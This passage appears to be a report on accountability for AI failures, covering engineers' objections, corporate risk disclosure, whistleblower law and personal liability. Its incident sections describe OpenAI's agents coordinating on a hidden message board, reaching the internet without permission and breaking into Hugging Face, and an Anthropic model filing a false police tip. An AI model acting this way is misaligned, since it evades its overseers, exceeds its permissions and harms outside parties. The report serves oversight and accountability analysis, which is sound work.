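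Later work suggests the problem persists. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, where poor records make it hard to find the point of failure or the company that could repair it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still relies on Widder and Nafus's interviews to explain how modular work spreads responsibility thinly, so this part of the argument rests on a small sample from before the chatbot boom.

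*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that the company at the end of the chain may not know about a risk, because suppliers keep information to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and some risks appear only when two suppliers' products interact. The paper proposes that the company using the system should keep the main responsibility, but regulators should also hold others responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. These criteria would also work well inside a company, where a tester may have the knowledge while a product manager has the control.

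### What engineers do when they object

Engineers who accept that a harm is their concern may still be unable to do much about it. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software engineers in the summer of 2022 about times when they had ethical concerns over their work, and interviewed 21 of them. The respondents had been coding for an average of 17 years, and many did not work on AI. Their most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

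An engineer's chance of getting a concern addressed depended heavily on how much of the business it threatened. When one engineer reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes, the company investigated eagerly and fixed it. The same engineer later objected to a feature that rounded off the locations of houses and could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He proposed adding a "maybe" answer for houses near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him. Another interviewee worked for a payday lender and thought the whole business was wrong, but saw no point in raising a concern that amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

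Some engineers acted on their concerns indirectly. One machine-learning researcher, worried about software that identifies people from their faces, persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that the team had too few staff for the harder project. The managers may have learned nothing about the ethical problem, however, and could choose differently once they had more staff.

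Others refused. An engineer working on hospital software told a manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not risk patients' lives by rushing out an update, and the managers reconsidered. Some people deliberately worked slowly, moved to another project or resigned. Resignation stopped a project when the engineer was hard to replace. In another case the company hired someone else, and the person who had turned down the work wondered whether taking the contract and doing it badly would have been better.

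Objecting could also put engineers' jobs and careers at risk. Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to object, while some immigrants risked having to leave the country if they lost their jobs. One interviewee said a director had told them their career in the aid sector was more or less over. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need more power to resolve ethical problems, since help with spotting them is not enough. The participants had volunteered because they had concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are or how often engineers succeed in resolving them.

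A larger survey gives some idea of how common these concerns are, though it asked different questions. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that researchers in Oslo analysed a research firm's 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half had felt regret about the social effects of a project at their current company. Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that watches citizens. People may behave differently when a manager asks them to build such a feature, but the answers fit the interviews, in which many engineers saw a problem and kept working.

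Engineers' bargaining power may also have fallen. In 2022, one of Widder and colleagues' interviewees argued that developers had a special duty to be difficult about ethics, because if they lost their jobs they could find new ones within a week or two. In early 2026, the founder of a software company told IT Brew that developers were more afraid of losing a job and not finding another.

### From the product manager to the company

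Product managers can do much more about a risk than engineers can, but they may have less reason to. One engineer in Widder and colleagues' study objected to an app that tracked workers' locations all the time, and suggested switching off the tracking whenever workers left the site. The manager, who controlled the hours needed to build the change, agreed about the privacy problem but refused to approve the change because it was too much work.

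The table gives the usual pattern at each level, with exceptions such as ethics staff who can reject an early idea and trust and safety staff who can close an account.

| Level | Duty | Power | Resources | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Build the system and report faults | Fix small problems, object, refuse or resign | Little time set aside for risk | May damage a career by objecting |
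| Product manager | Deliver the product and often own its risks | Set priorities and usually the launch date | Control the team's time | Feels a late launch sooner than a later harm |
| Specialist team | Test, advise or investigate | Usually recommend | Depend on others for data, time and computing power | May answer for a problem it could not stop |
| Executive | Decide which risks to accept | Approve, delay or overrule | Divide money and staff between teams | Reputation and position, but seldom a personal penalty |
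| Company | Obey the law | Acts only through its people | Has the most | Fines, lawsuits and lost customers |

Executives are the first people in the table who can both make a major decision and fund a safer alternative. They depend on everyone below them for information. A chief executive may truthfully say afterwards that they never heard about a failed test, and a company can develop habits that keep such news from reaching the top without anyone planning it.

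### Which risks companies acknowledge

Companies can also fail to accept a risk as theirs. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared the AI risks that large companies mention in public with the risks that experts think those companies should address. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents from the companies' websites, including an annual report from every company.

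A language model searched the relevant passages for any of 24 risks, and people checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. The researchers also emailed the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and sixteen replied.

The expert opinions came from a separate study, in which 272 specialists rated companies over three rounds. They rated how responsible each kind of company, from developers of general-purpose AI to companies that only deploy it, was for each risk. "Responsible" combined an obligation to lead, the skills and resources to act, and a part in causing the harm. This definition is broader than a legal duty and fairly close to the duty, power and resources in the table above.

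Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the risks experts held companies most responsible for and the risks the companies acknowledged. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Of all 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000.

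Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their industry vulnerable to it. The likelihood rose by about seven percentage points for each step on a five-point scale of vulnerability. A plausible explanation is that companies write these documents largely for investors, who are more interested in risks to the company than in harm it could do to others.

Public disclosure is an imperfect measure of how a company handles risk. A bank might manage a danger carefully and say nothing, perhaps to keep an advantage over competitors, while another company might copy a paragraph about discrimination into its annual report and do no more. Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies described some measure against AI risk, but they rarely explained which risk it addressed. The documents date from early 2026 or before. The expert ratings apply to types of company, so they can't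 show whether a particular company has neglected its job.

The study therefore suggests only that outsiders can't rely on public documents to find out which risks a company has accepted as its own. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was publicly traded when the researchers chose the sample. Two incidents at those companies show more about what happens inside.

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

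OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice a problem before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responding staff traced to agents using the message board. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

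On 5 July, after a related outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team made repairs, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. At least two groups of employees had therefore seen part of the problem, but the people deciding whether it was safe to continue did not know what those groups knew.

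The main part of the attack ran from 8 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI received another internal alert on 19 July, connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July, and publicly took responsibility on 21 July. Forlini (2026) describes this sequence in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

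The on-call staff made the most visible decision, but they probably don't deserve all the blame. They had to judge an unfamiliar kind of event, and stopping an evaluation would have interrupted colleagues' work. More senior people presumably decided how much monitoring these evaluations received. OpenAI already had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

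OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a substantial improvement on paper, because staff would need evidence to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop the evaluation. A responder who pauses an expensive run over a false alert can also cite the rule to justify the decision.

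The public knows about these decisions mainly because OpenAI described them. METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, also investigated, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the weeks when employees saw the early signs.

### The lawsuit over the attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on 16 November, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The suit also lists 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may name later. It names no engineer, manager or executive as a defendant.

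According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, despite telling the public it tested them under strict controls. He also cites more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, a number OpenAI itself reported to the state. These were not 80 confirmed attacks on other companies.

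OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Infosecurity Magazine partly supports this, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed testing incidents of their own. But a company can still manage a common technical problem badly, and the warnings in May and June concern OpenAI's management. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state wants each defendant to pay a $2,500 penalty for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each organisation would pay $200,000, less than the salary OpenAI has advertised for one safety researcher. The court could count violations differently, and the state's other demands matter more. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered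 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Anthropic and the false police tip

The second incident did much less damage. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including government sites, during evaluations and internal use. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

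Detecting an incident and reporting it are separate jobs. Engineers have to notice that a model has contacted a real police force, and then someone needs the authority to call the police and explain. Better monitoring could speed up detection, but a company could still take weeks to report the incident while lawyers and communications staff discussed what to say. It therefore needs a named person who must contact the affected organisation by a set deadline.

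The law probably did not set a deadline here. California's 15-day rule applies to critical safety incidents, and a tip that nobody acted on is unlikely to count as one. But a false tip about a murder could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, who would have no way of knowing that an AI company's test had caused it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both answered publicly for what their models had done. Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself and announced it before OpenAI understood its own part in it. The Philadelphia police were unlikely to recognise one false tip as the work of an AI model, so they depended on Anthropic to find the mistake and admit it.

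### Who bears the legal consequences

The law mostly holds organisations responsible for AI failures, and the penalties in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act generally apply to them. Employees can be sued or prosecuted for their own wrongdoing, as Vasquez was, but employers usually pay for ordinary mistakes at work.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI is one exception at the executive level. It names Sam Altman personally, along with five OpenAI companies, and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). To win against Altman, the state will probably have to show what he knew or did, which is difficult when many people contributed to a decision.

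British financial regulators make it easier to identify who is responsible by settling part of the question in advance. Under the Senior Managers regime, which began in banking in 2016, regulators must approve anyone appointed to the most senior posts, and each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager only if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

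A regulator held an executive personally responsible for a technology failure at the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, one of them fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised a crucial supplier properly. Abarca had not written the software, but he was senior enough to demand better evidence that it was ready.

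Under a similar rule for AI developers, investigators of the Hugging Face attack would start with the executive responsible for research security. They would ask why the evaluations lacked the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere, and whether on-call staff had clear instructions for stopping a run. They would treat the responder who let the evaluation continue as a witness rather than the obvious culprit.

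### Whom California protects for speaking up

Investigators can ask questions only if they learn that something went wrong, and employees are often the first to know. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers, but it covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act.

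This definition clearly covers someone who tests a model for biological risks. It is less clear whether it covers a product manager who hears about a bad result in a meeting, or an infrastructure engineer who notices strange activity in the logs. It appears not to cover contractors who review conversations, because they are not the developer's employees. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report violations of the law, but a dangerous model may not violate any law.

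Employees may safely report only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list, which matters in disputes like the one over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR. A researcher who thinks an outside evaluator has missed something would be safer telling the attorney general than the evaluator.

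Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report monthly on the investigation and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If this works, a warning can reach the board without the agreement of every manager in between. However, it could take up to three months to get there, and the first warning at OpenAI came less than two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

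### Should individuals be liable?

The case for personal liability is strongest for executives. When only the company pays, its shareholders bear the cost, and an executive who rushed a launch may already have collected the bonus. The prospect of a personal fine or a ban from senior posts gives the executive a reason to ask for the test results without being pressed.

Companies may shift liability downwards. A company could name a head of testing as the person responsible for a model's safety without giving them computing time or the power to delay a launch, then present them to regulators after an accident. That person would be a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. *No One to Blame* (2026) warns against sharing responsibility too widely, but naming one powerless person is no better. Regulators would have to check who was named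 and what powers and budget that person actually had.

Liability can also encourage people to hide problems. An engineer who writes "this model may be dangerous" in a message creates evidence against a colleague, and perhaps against themselves, so people may stop writing down such concerns. OpenAI's public account includes the on-call staff's decision to let the evaluation continue. If the person who made that decision had faced a fine, the company might have been less frank and the staff less willing to help.

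American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a programme that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI companies and their regulators could do the same for engineers and on-call staff, while keeping personal penalties for executives who had the power and resources to prevent a harm but did not take reasonable steps.

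People who conceal a warning or pursue the person who raised it should have no such protection. British regulators applied this principle in 2018 when they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a senior employee.
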